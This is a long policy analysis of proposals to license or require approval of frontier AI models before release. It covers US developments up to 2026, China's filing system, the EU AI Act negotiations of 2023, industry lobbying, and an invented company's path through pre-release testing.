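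OpenAI has moved away from its 2023 position. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises the company's new framework as three proposals for Congress: turn existing state AI laws into federal law and override the states, strengthen the government's AI testing centre, and prepare society for attacks. None of the three would require a licence. OpenAI did agree in June 2026 to voluntary government review before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

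In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that kept the idea of a check before release but changed its design. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. ControlAI still publishes its licensing plan. It is unclear whether the Ada Lovelace Institute would argue for the full FDA model in 2026.

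The idea of requiring approval before release is back in Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, as a full licensing system that requires such approval. Senate negotiators had already drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because a company can release its model unless the government acts.

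### Can anyone test for safety?

Many critics object to licensing on the grounds that nobody knows how to show that a general-purpose model is safe. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argues that the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, where testers can check whether a product is safe and effective. It expects that applying this approach to foundation models would raise problems that may be impossible to solve. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that a term like "dangerous capabilities" is hard to turn into a rule. It recommends audits and reports of harmful incidents, which could help the government learn about the risks without hiring a large staff.

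Supporters of licensing concede much of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities, and *Certified Safe* lists reliable experiments as an unsolved challenge. It proposes writing a separate list of requirements for each model and improving the tests before a licensing law takes effect. A weak test can also do harm, because official approval may persuade people to trust a model that nobody has examined properly.

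There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an online essay, objects that "proven safe" is a comforting phrase without a clear meaning. But as Koessler and colleagues explain, a company that releases a model already accepts some level of risk on behalf of everyone else, usually without saying how much. Under licensing, a public authority would decide how much risk to accept.

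I find this reply only partly convincing in its usual form, because a company can decide on a hunch, while an authority has to justify a refusal, possibly in court. Approval could more easily begin with requirements that inspectors can check today, such as protection against theft, than with a general finding that a model is safe.

### Enforcement and the power of large companies

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue mainly that governments could not enforce a licence and that licensing would strengthen the largest companies.

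They argue that the government would have to monitor data centres to catch criminals who train models without applying for approval, and that this monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Their other example is Falcon, a language model that anyone can download. Its developers trained it on 384 chips in 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

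Falcon shows that capable models can be cheap, but a high threshold would not have covered it. At 40% utilisation, its training took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the EU threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible. They expect this to gain "a few years of time" at most, because the cost of a given capability keeps falling. If so, the value of licensing depends on what governments do with those years. Anderljung and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences.

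Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the market would become concentrated because only a handful of companies could afford to comply. Thousands of applications would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws. Every employer might reject the same job applicant because they all use the same model to sort CVs. Those few companies would also have great influence over what chatbots will discuss and which opinions they express.

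Both claims can be true if honest small firms obey the law while criminals ignore it, although a rule that nobody can enforce should not keep competitors out. A high threshold would exempt most small firms, but not the next company trying to catch up with the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues recommend public money to help smaller developers comply, which would lower their costs but not necessarily shorten their wait for approval.

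### Influence over the regulator

A regulator that depends on companies for information and expertise may start to serve their interests, a problem called regulatory capture. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the 2023 lobbying for licensing as an example. Anderljung and colleagues propose standard protections, including independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated. OpenAI later changed its position, which makes it harder to explain the proposals purely as a plan by large companies to keep rivals out, though the company may have adapted to a different government.

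Another danger is that politicians control the regulator too closely, as recent events in the United States suggest. The executive order of 2 June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group. It received the go-ahead for a broad release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law.

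The US government finished its "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress warns that secret rules could let a president delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through, or give one political party early access. It still thinks the government may need the power to restrict dangerous models temporarily, but wants public reasons, court review and a possible veto by Congress.

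The American case is good evidence against informal approval, but weaker evidence against a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal. Such a law would remove much of the secrecy that made the American decisions hard to check.

### Open weights, delay and speech

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. An authority cannot recall the downloaded copies, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. A licence for open release would therefore have to cover what people might do with the model after changing it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest not publishing weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect openness to improve safety because many different groups can then examine the models and find their flaws. Their argument is strongest for flaws that developers can repair, and weaker if a model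 gives dangerous advice and people already have copies.

Delay is a serious problem in a fast-moving industry. An early draft of the 2026 executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, an online commentary, describes as longer than a product cycle. The final order allows 30 days. The two American interventions were shorter still. GPT-5.6 waited about 12 days for a broad release. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. Both reviews were improvised, so they are little guide to how long a thorough one would take. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by agreeing on the requirements and experiments while the model is still in training.

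*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also raises a constitutional problem. Language models produce text, and American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. They could strike down a licensing law even if its tests were excellent.

### China's system of prior checks

China has required checks on public generative AI services since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

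In practice, the regulator examines the documents in a "filing" and companies wait for its acceptance before a public launch, so filing is more than notification. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services. Companies that build an application on an accepted model can use a simpler local registration.

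The tests have numerical pass marks. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or trade secrets. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions and runs at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions. The provider can do this testing itself or hire someone, and officials may then put their own questions to the service.

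China's experience shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping the industry. It is weaker evidence that an authority can judge the dangers most Western proposals address. China requires review when a service could influence the public, regardless of the model's training compute, and a central aim is to keep political content under state control. Checking whether a chatbot refuses a forbidden question is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

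### An invented model goes through the steps

Suppose a European company called Halden plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, will take about 72 days at 40% utilisation. Suppose also that a law along the lines of *Certified Safe* required separate approvals to train and to release any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

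Halden applies on 1 January. It submits its compute estimate, timetable, security plan and forecast of the model's abilities. Inspectors visit the data centre and find that too many employees can copy the weights. Halden restricts access, and the authority allows training to start on 1 February.

While the chips are running, Halden and the authority agree on the tests for release. In one test, testers will try 1,000 times to get detailed help with making a virus more dangerous, and the model may give it no more than 10 times. The authority bases this limit on its experts' judgment, not on a calculation of expected deaths. The experts think that a stricter limit would block useful research and a looser one would be reckless.

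Training ends in mid-April. Halden spends six weeks improving the model and applies for release on 1 June, which gives the authority until 31 July to decide. Outside testers get dangerous help in 30 of their 1,000 attempts. If companies declared their own conformity, Halden would judge this result itself and might decide that its other safeguards were sufficient. Under approval before release, it has to prove that the model meets the standard, so it improves its filters and asks for another test. In the second test, the testers succeed eight times.

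The second result arrives on 28 July. If it had come a week later, the rule on silence would have determined whether Halden could release the model automatically or had to keep waiting. On 30 July the authority approves the model on the condition that Halden offers it only through its own servers, checks the identity of users who want advanced help with biology, and repeats the tests every three months.

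In the October tests, testers using a newly discovered trick get dangerous help in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The authority suspends permission for the biology features, and Halden switches them off for all users the same afternoon. If Halden had published the weights in July, people with their own copies could have kept using those features.

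## The proposals for the largest models put to EU negotiators in 2023

No EU institution proposed in 2023 that a public authority should approve large AI models before release, but Parliament and the Spanish Presidency of the Council wanted companies to take certain steps first. In October the Presidency suggested mandatory tests by outside experts, but it had dropped them by the end of November. Proposals from the same months also introduced a size threshold, at first without a figure and then at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the number in the final Act.

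### Parliament's duties for every foundation model

The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 added Article 28b, which covered all foundation models regardless of size. A provider would have had to make sure that its model complied with the article before releasing it, whether it planned to sell the model on its own, build it into a product or give it away under an open-source licence.

The provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It had to check its training data for bias, test the model extensively, protect it against attackers and write documentation for the companies that would build on it. It also had to enter the model in an EU database and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of generative AI had extra duties, such as publishing a summary of the copyrighted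 material in their training data.

The provider decided for itself whether it had met these requirements. Article 28b mentioned independent experts, but only as an example of a suitable way to assess a model. The provider did not have to wait for an answer after registering. The system resembled the EU's rules for cosmetics and toys.

Parliament also required providers to document the risks they could not remove, but the article did not specify how serious those risks had to be to rule out a release. Parliament was stricter with organisations that use high-risk systems. They had to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it for the first time. If they could not draw up a detailed plan to reduce the harm, they had to refrain from using the system and inform the national authority. For example, an employer that found no way to stop a CV sorter from discriminating could not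 have used it.

Training compute had only a small role in this text. Providers had to document how much computing power they used and how long training took. Parliament also planned an AI Office, an independent EU body whose tasks under Article 56b included publishing guidelines on the thresholds at which training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". Article 28b attached no extra duties to that label. Bas (2023) pointed out in *RCG Position Paper* that the guidelines would matter more if legal duties depended on them.

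### A campaign group's threshold of 10^24 FLOP

In an October 2023 paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on policies to reduce the risks of advanced AI, Guillem Bas proposed that the Act create a separate class of "frontier models" with stricter duties. The class would start at 10^24 FLOP, about three times the training compute of GPT-3. Only seven models exceeded that threshold at the time.

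He argued that a threshold would spare smaller providers, and that duties could be stricter if they applied to only a handful of companies. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would include models that posed less risk. He wanted the AI Office to update the threshold regularly. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, and experience managing older models a reason to raise it.

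The figure was low enough to cause problems for his own argument. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in computing time. Many more companies than the makers of those seven models could afford that amount, and Bas noted that the cost of computing halves roughly every 30 months. The stricter duties would have applied to only a handful of companies if the AI Office had kept raising the threshold. Bas also acknowledged that some narrow systems, such as drug discovery models and AI-powered malware, carry serious risks with much less compute, so he wanted to combine compute with other measures.

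Under his proposal, independent auditors would lead the evaluation of each frontier model. They would check whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers, and whether it tends to use them. They would also have to consider capabilities that users might add after release, for example by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a program that lets it act on its own. The auditors would report their results to the AI Office and the Commission.

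Bas wrote that these results should be "crucial" in assessing whether a model was safe to sell, but the clauses he drafted for the Act would not have required anyone's permission to sell one. They required evaluation by independent experts and the reduction of risk to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable", without specifying who would make that judgement. These experts would have had more influence than those in Parliament's text, whose involvement was optional, but they would not have had the power to grant or refuse a certificate.

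He also wanted providers to release frontier models gradually, keep records of use and prepare for emergencies, including by planning how to restrict or shut down a model. Providers of open-source frontier models would not be exempt, although smaller open-source models could be.

Bas drew on work by other groups that were trying to influence the Act. He took the idea of special compliance staff at AI companies from Moës and colleagues at The Future Society, and the idea of checking customers' identities from Brakel and Uuk at the Future of Life Institute. *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, another paper for the trilogues, came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It made the more basic argument that the original developers should have duties, because the people who made a model are the best placed, or the only ones able, to address some risks.

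### The Presidency's plan for outside testing

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the strictest proposal from an institution. In this note of 17 October, the Spanish Presidency described possible compromises with Parliament and asked the member states' ambassadors for their views. The note does not yet contain legal text on foundation models.

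The Presidency proposed light duties for all foundation models. Before release, a provider would evaluate its model with standard tests and document how it had trained the model. The documentation would include the results of internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff try to make the model fail or cause harm. After release, the provider would give information to companies building on the model and let them test it.

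Providers of "very capable" foundation models would have additional duties. Before releasing or retraining one, the provider would have to let outside experts red-team it and send the results to the AI Office. The provider would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including those to society as a whole. Once the model was on the market, independent auditors would regularly check whether the provider was following the rules.

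The AI Office would vet the outside testers and keep a register from which companies could choose them. This partly addressed the problem of companies hiring lenient testers, although a company could still pick the most lenient one on the register. The Presidency also suggested funding the Office's extra staff with levies on the companies it supervised.

Widely used general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, formed a third group. One with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users would need outside red-teaming and a risk-management system. The Presidency put both numbers in square brackets to show they were provisional. The end-user number is the same as the user threshold in the Digital Services Act. A company that reached either number could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks that come with wide use.

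The Presidency defined very capable models as those that go beyond the current state of the art and that people may not yet fully understand. Because nobody had a good way to measure these capabilities, it proposed using training compute as a substitute. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the AI Office, and could try to show in the notification that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, such as after a warning from scientists, the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable.

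The October note proposed a mechanism very similar to the one in the final Act, but gave no number for the compute threshold. It suggested using the amount of compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so the stricter rules would mainly have affected models that did not exist yet. The Presidency also considered measuring models by the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on them.

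#### What the AI Office could do with a bad result

Suppose Halden, the invented company from the previous section, had made a very capable model under the October plan, and outside testers had got dangerous help with a virus from it in 30 of 1,000 attempts. Halden would have had to send this result to the AI Office and apply its own system for reducing risks. The plan set no pass mark, so Halden could then have released the model without waiting for the Office to read the report.

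The AI Office could then act on an alert, investigate and, as a last resort, suspend the model. The Presidency did not specify whether the Office could do this before the model was on sale. Even if it could, the model would go on sale unless officials noticed a problem and stepped in.

Elsewhere in the same note, the Presidency proposed an approval rule for real-world tests of high-risk systems. The Council's earlier position had let such a test go ahead unless the authority objected within 30 days. The Presidency now wanted the authority to approve the test and its plan, although approval would be assumed if the authority did not respond within 45 days. The Presidency did not propose a similar rule for the release of very capable models.

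### The drafts of early November

The fourth trilogue on 24 October ended without an agreement on foundation models, according to the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November. On 7 November the Presidency proposed rules for supervising foundation models and a new name, "high-impact", for the most powerful ones.

The law firm Akin's summary, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), describes a system in which the Commission alone would enforce certain duties for foundation models. The Commission could investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could require a provider to give it access to the model. If it found a violation, it could impose sanctions or order the provider to comply.

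High-impact models would still undergo red-teaming, but either internal or qualified external teams could do it, whereas the Presidency's October proposal had required external teams. The change was substantial because a company's own testers know the model well but work for people who want to release it.

Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded the next day with their own proposal for identifying high-impact models. It had four preliminary criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Members of Parliament were due to discuss it on 9 November. Taylor Wessing reports that, on the same day, some governments in a Council working group objected to any regulation of foundation models.

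On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise to break the deadlock. It applied the tiers to general-purpose AI and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* says the compromise kept the tiered approach but weakened the regulation overall. The compromise became the basis for further talks.

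At a meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators asked for binding rules on the evaluation, testing and cybersecurity of models with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. One idea was for the AI Office to examine a model's documentation and evaluate the model itself. This would have let officials form their own view, but Agence Europe does not report any proposal to make companies wait for the result before releasing a model. The Presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

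### The text of 28 November

The Presidency's next proposal was stricter than that reply suggests. The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November contains draft articles that set binding duties, which companies could meet by following a code of practice. Companies that did not follow an approved code would have to show the Commission that they complied in another way.

Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it with standardised tests, document it, inform the companies building on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect their models against intruders and work with the Commission on the codes.

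The duty to use outside testers was gone. Red-teaming appeared only among the topics for the technical documentation, in which a provider had to describe its adversarial testing "where applicable". Officials would no longer receive independent test results for each of the largest models before its release.

#### Two ways to count as a systemic risk

The Presidency now proposed to presume that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute had "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model would be classed as having systemic risk.

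A model could also enter the stricter class by having a significant impact on the EU market. The law would presume this impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. In October the same number had applied to systems such as chatbots. The new proposal dropped the threshold of 45 million end users.

The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting either condition. The provider could argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, did not present systemic risks, and the Commission would decide whether the arguments were good enough. The AI Office could also place other models in the class after looking at their parameters, training data, training costs and test results.

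It was unclear when a company had to notify the Commission. Read literally, the two-week rule would have given the Commission early warning, because a training run can cross 10^26 FLOP months before release. But the definition of a general-purpose model excluded models used for research, development and prototyping before release, so a company could have argued that it had nothing to notify until its model was on the market.

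#### Checks after release

The Commission would enforce these rules through the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists could alert it to dangerous models, and companies that had built products on a model could complain about its provider. The Commission could test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider was complying or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk. The Presidency called these tests "ex-post evaluations", meaning evaluations after the fact.

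If an evaluation raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission could request measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A provider that ignored the request could be fined a percentage of its turnover, which the Presidency left blank. These powers were at least as broad as the suspension proposed in October. Most of the measures the Presidency had dropped since then were checks before release.

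The note also dealt with the loophole for providers that forbid high-risk uses in their terms. A footnote states that such a provider should also build in technical barriers, such as making the system refuse certain requests. The Presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Parliament's Article 28b had no such exemption.

### How the number moved

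The Presidency's figure, 10^26 operations, was a hundred times the one Bas had suggested a month earlier and matched the reporting threshold in the American executive order of October 2023. The 10,000 chips that need 29 days for 10^25 operations would need about 290 days for 10^26.

The negotiators then lowered the figure by a factor of ten. The final Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP (Fortune, 2025). That is midway between the other two figures on a logarithmic scale, but the drafts do not show that anyone intended it as a compromise.

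This last change had a large practical effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the final threshold but would have been well below the November one. Halden's model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have used half the compute needed for the November presumption, but it would still have been in the stricter class if 10,000 businesses had registered to use it.

The user threshold became less important in the final Act. *Annex XIII*, which lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model, still includes the threshold of 10,000 business users. It also lists the number of registered end users, without a figure.

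| Text | How it identified the largest models | Testing and release | Who would check | Could an authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 14 June | No separate class; AI Office guidelines on "large training runs" | The provider tests the model, makes sure it complies and registers it | The provider | No |
| Bas, October | 10^24 FLOP at first, later combined with other measures | Independent evaluation | Outside auditors, who report to the AI Office and the Commission | No approval step |
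| Presidency, 17 October | Compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025 | Outside red-teaming, with the results sent to the AI Office | Vetted testers before release, auditors afterwards | No; suspension as a last resort |
| Presidency, 7 November | "High-impact" models | Internal or external red-teaming | The Commission | No approval step; orders and sanctions for violations |
| Parliament's lead negotiators, 8 November | Four criteria with firm thresholds | Not part of the criteria | Not part of the criteria | Not part of the criteria |
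| Presidency, 28 November, after the Commission's compromise | 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users, or a decision by the AI Office | The provider evaluates the model; no duty to use outside testers | The Commission, through the AI Office, after release | No; restriction, withdrawal or recall after an evaluation |

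## The case made by companies and by France, Germany and Italy

In October 2023, technology companies criticized the Spanish Presidency's plan for the largest models, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy joined them in November. They objected to the special class for the most capable models and to the tests by outside experts before release. They did not need to argue against prior approval, because no EU institution had proposed it.

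The companies and the three governments make most of their case in three documents: a non-paper by Google, a joint statement by an association of AI companies and the German developer Aleph Alpha, and a joint non-paper by the governments. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, explains that campaigners used freedom of information requests to Sweden to obtain papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to governments.

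### Regulating uses instead of models

In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued that the safety of a general-purpose system depends on what people use it for. It wanted the Act to cover such systems only in high-risk applications, in line with the Commission's 2021 draft.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, put the argument more bluntly on 16 November, writing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C. Criminals can use C to write malware, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

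The comparison has a weakness, because C is of little use to a criminal who cannot program, whereas a model may supply the knowledge he lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply by a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, points out that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading a disease. It adds that OpenAI charges customers for access to its models, so the models are products in their own right.

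The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 businesses, including companies that build on these models, sided with the three governments and wanted the law to focus on applications. But it also asked for a short list of minimum duties for model developers, including documentation for their business customers. Without that documentation, a small firm using a model for a high-risk purpose would take on a legal liability it had no way to judge.

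The association expected such firms either to avoid the technology or to buy from developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal costs. A rule that did not cover models could therefore have driven business to the largest companies. The association's objection is stronger evidence than a campaign group's, because the association shared the governments' aim of protecting European developers.

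### What to measure instead of compute

Google argued that if lawmakers insisted on a separate class of models, they should define it by performance in tests and ignore compute, user numbers and the amount of training data. It gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, only one of which the developer had checked for bias and kept testing.

That is a fair criticism of compute, but Google conceded in the same paper that performance tests were "not commonly established or defined". Lawmakers could not yet use them to decide which companies had duties, which is why the Presidency had proposed compute as a substitute.

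Google wanted voluntary codes to fill the gap. The Commission, industry and outside experts would choose the tests that determined which models the rules covered, so companies would have helped decide whether they had any duties. Google also acknowledged that capability differs from risk, since a weaker model can be more dangerous if its developer releases it in a form that lets users remove the safety filters. Its objection to using compute therefore applies in part to its own alternative.

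In its paper, Google asked negotiators to drop the group for widely used systems and proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models. *Byte by byte* overstates this request, reporting that Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced foundation models.

Its case against counting users was stronger than its case for performance tests. A system used by a few decision-makers in a critical sector can do more damage than one that millions of people use for trivial tasks. Criminals will seek out a useful tool even if few people use it. The developer may also never learn how many people use its model through other companies' products.

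The European AI Forum published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* on 24 October 2023 with Aleph Alpha and two smaller companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. They accepted the idea of tiers but rejected compute as the dividing line, arguing that any fixed threshold would need constant updating and would be easy to get around.

In describing compute, they mistook FLOPS for a speed, although the Presidency meant a count of operations. They also wrongly linked the figure to CPUs, the ordinary processors in a computer, rather than GPUs, the chips on which developers do most of the training. From this they concluded that compute has no correlation with capability, except that a model with a high figure may be "large". The data on 231 language models described earlier contradict that conclusion, at least for how well models predict text.

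The signatories wanted the rules to depend on whether a model was open. All developers of foundation models would have to document their models and red-team them internally. Developers that also published the model, an account of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would face stricter rules.

Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister, preferred a threshold based on the number of users, a measure Google had rejected. In 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that strict duties would be acceptable for companies with enough users to shape a market, as in the Digital Services Act (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Google, the Forum and O all opposed a compute threshold, but Google wanted to rely on tests, the Forum on openness and O on user numbers.

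### Outside tests before release

Google called mandatory testing before launch disproportionate. It said the industry had no settled standards for how much access testers needed or which weaknesses they should look for. Qualified testers were scarce, it argued, and the same people might see the secrets of several competing companies. Because publishing the weaknesses they found could help attackers, Google offered to disclose its red-teaming methods but not the results.

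Some of these objections did not apply to the Presidency's plan, which would have had companies send the results to the AI Office rather than publish them. The shortage of testers was a more serious problem, but only a few companies would have needed them. *Byte by byte* cites an estimate by The Future Society, a policy research group, that about ten providers would fall into the top class.

Google's comparison with car safety also supports approval before release. Google asked lawmakers to think of crash tests for cars rather than inspections of how a factory makes them. In the EU, crash tests are part of the approval that a new type of car needs from a national authority before the manufacturer can sell it.

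Independent testing had other opponents. Microsoft asked governments to delete the references to independent experts from Parliament's text. In August 2023 the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Microsoft did accept rules for the most powerful models, arguing in a paper of 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable category. Corporate Europe Observatory sees the date, four days before the Presidency's note, as proof that Microsoft had inside information. That is plausible, but the paper does not show who told Microsoft or how much the company knew.

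Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories accepted outside testing. They adopted almost all of the Presidency's plan, including vetted testers before release and independent auditors afterwards, but proposed applying it to every closed model, regardless of size.

Under the division by openness, Halden, the invented company from the earlier examples, would have needed outside testers if it kept its model on its own servers, but not if it published the weights, even though nobody could then recall the copies. The exemption was also vague. Developers could hold back material to protect intellectual property and business secrets, but the statement does not explain how much they could withhold and still count as open.

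Even so, Aleph Alpha, a leading European developer, had signed a document accepting outside tests before release. That makes it harder to argue that such tests were impossible for European companies. Aleph Alpha may not have wanted the tests, though. In its own lobbying papers, it insisted that the law should regulate only applications, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and a joint statement may contain concessions to the other signatories.

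### The breakdown of 10 November and the joint paper

Mangin reports in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that by early November several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the Presidency's tiers. On 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting with the Council. Taylor Wessing reports that the meeting ended two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

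The law firm dates the setback to 9 November, while *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November. Most likely, governments objected in the Council's working group on the first day and Parliament's team left the joint meeting on the next.

On 15 November Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei said a possible solution was to leave foundation models to a future AI body and later Commission measures. He said he did not want this outcome, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Three days later the three governments circulated their paper.

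Italy, France and Germany wrote in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* that the risks lie in the application of AI systems, not in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, based on G7 principles.

The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes how its model works and what it can and cannot do. A card might list the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security red-teaming. A public body could help write guidelines and check that companies applied them. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

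There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, but only once officials had analysed the failures and assessed the impact of a sanctions system. Bareis objected that a rule without enforcement can hardly be mandatory. He also claimed that the plan had no external check, which goes slightly too far, since a public body could have checked the cards. But that body could not have fined anyone or stopped a release, so a developer could have published a card with alarming test results and put the model on sale the same day.

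The phrase "un-tested norms" describes a real problem with rules on dangerous capabilities, because even Google admitted that the tests were immature. It is a much weaker objection to duties on documentation or protection against theft, which companies already knew how to carry out. The proposed alternative was not well tested either, since the G7 had published its code for AI developers less than three weeks earlier.

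The governments also rejected two tiers without giving a specific reason, which is surprising because they wanted to protect small developers. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to the largest companies emerge without heavy restrictions, as Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, noted. A single tier suits small developers only if its duties are very light. The governments may also have hoped that their own companies would soon build models large enough for the upper tier.

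### The cost to European developers

The economic argument was that strict rules would destroy Europe's few model developers before they could compete with American companies. In October 2023 O said the Act, depending on its final text, "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow, as VentureBeat later reported.

DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), which many national industry associations signed, said that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act when it put one AI product on the market. But that figure is for a product, so it is weak evidence of what duties for foundation models would cost. Good documentation from a model's developer might even reduce compliance costs for a small company building on the model.

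Stanford CRFM tried to estimate the cost of disclosure rules for models. On a list that included training compute, test results and permitted uses, it rated the cost of most items as "minimal" because developers already record the information. Descriptions of the training data and of the risks would cost somewhat more. These informal judgements left out lawyers' fees, and the centre could not confidently price the stricter duties for high-impact models. It asked companies to say which items were so expensive. Neither side had a reliable estimate of what the disputed duties would cost.

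After the deal, Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, said the final version was fine. The text had changed since November, so their remarks do not prove that the earlier drafts were harmless.

Later events do not settle whether the companies and governments were right. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Mistral was the only one left of several European start-ups that might have competed with OpenAI and Google. Rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, and Aleph Alpha had moved towards AI services for businesses. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that, in July 2025, the company planned to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's Code of Practice.

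The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply when these companies changed course, so the cost of complying with them cannot be the main reason for the change. Fear of future rules may still have put off investors. O himself told the French inquiry in 2026 that the first problem for European AI companies was a lack of money. He still thought it senseless to regulate a model's power when the same power could serve weather forecasters, drug researchers or people looking for cat videos. He also wondered whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act.

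He also said under oath that a company must request authorisation once the computing power needed to train a model passes a certain level. This is wrong, because the Act requires notification, not permission.

### What is known about the lobbying

There is good evidence that both European developers had access to senior politicians. Mistral had about 20 employees in 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral was also invited to dinner with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, along with Dust, another French start-up. Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had announced a decision based on something he had said the week before.

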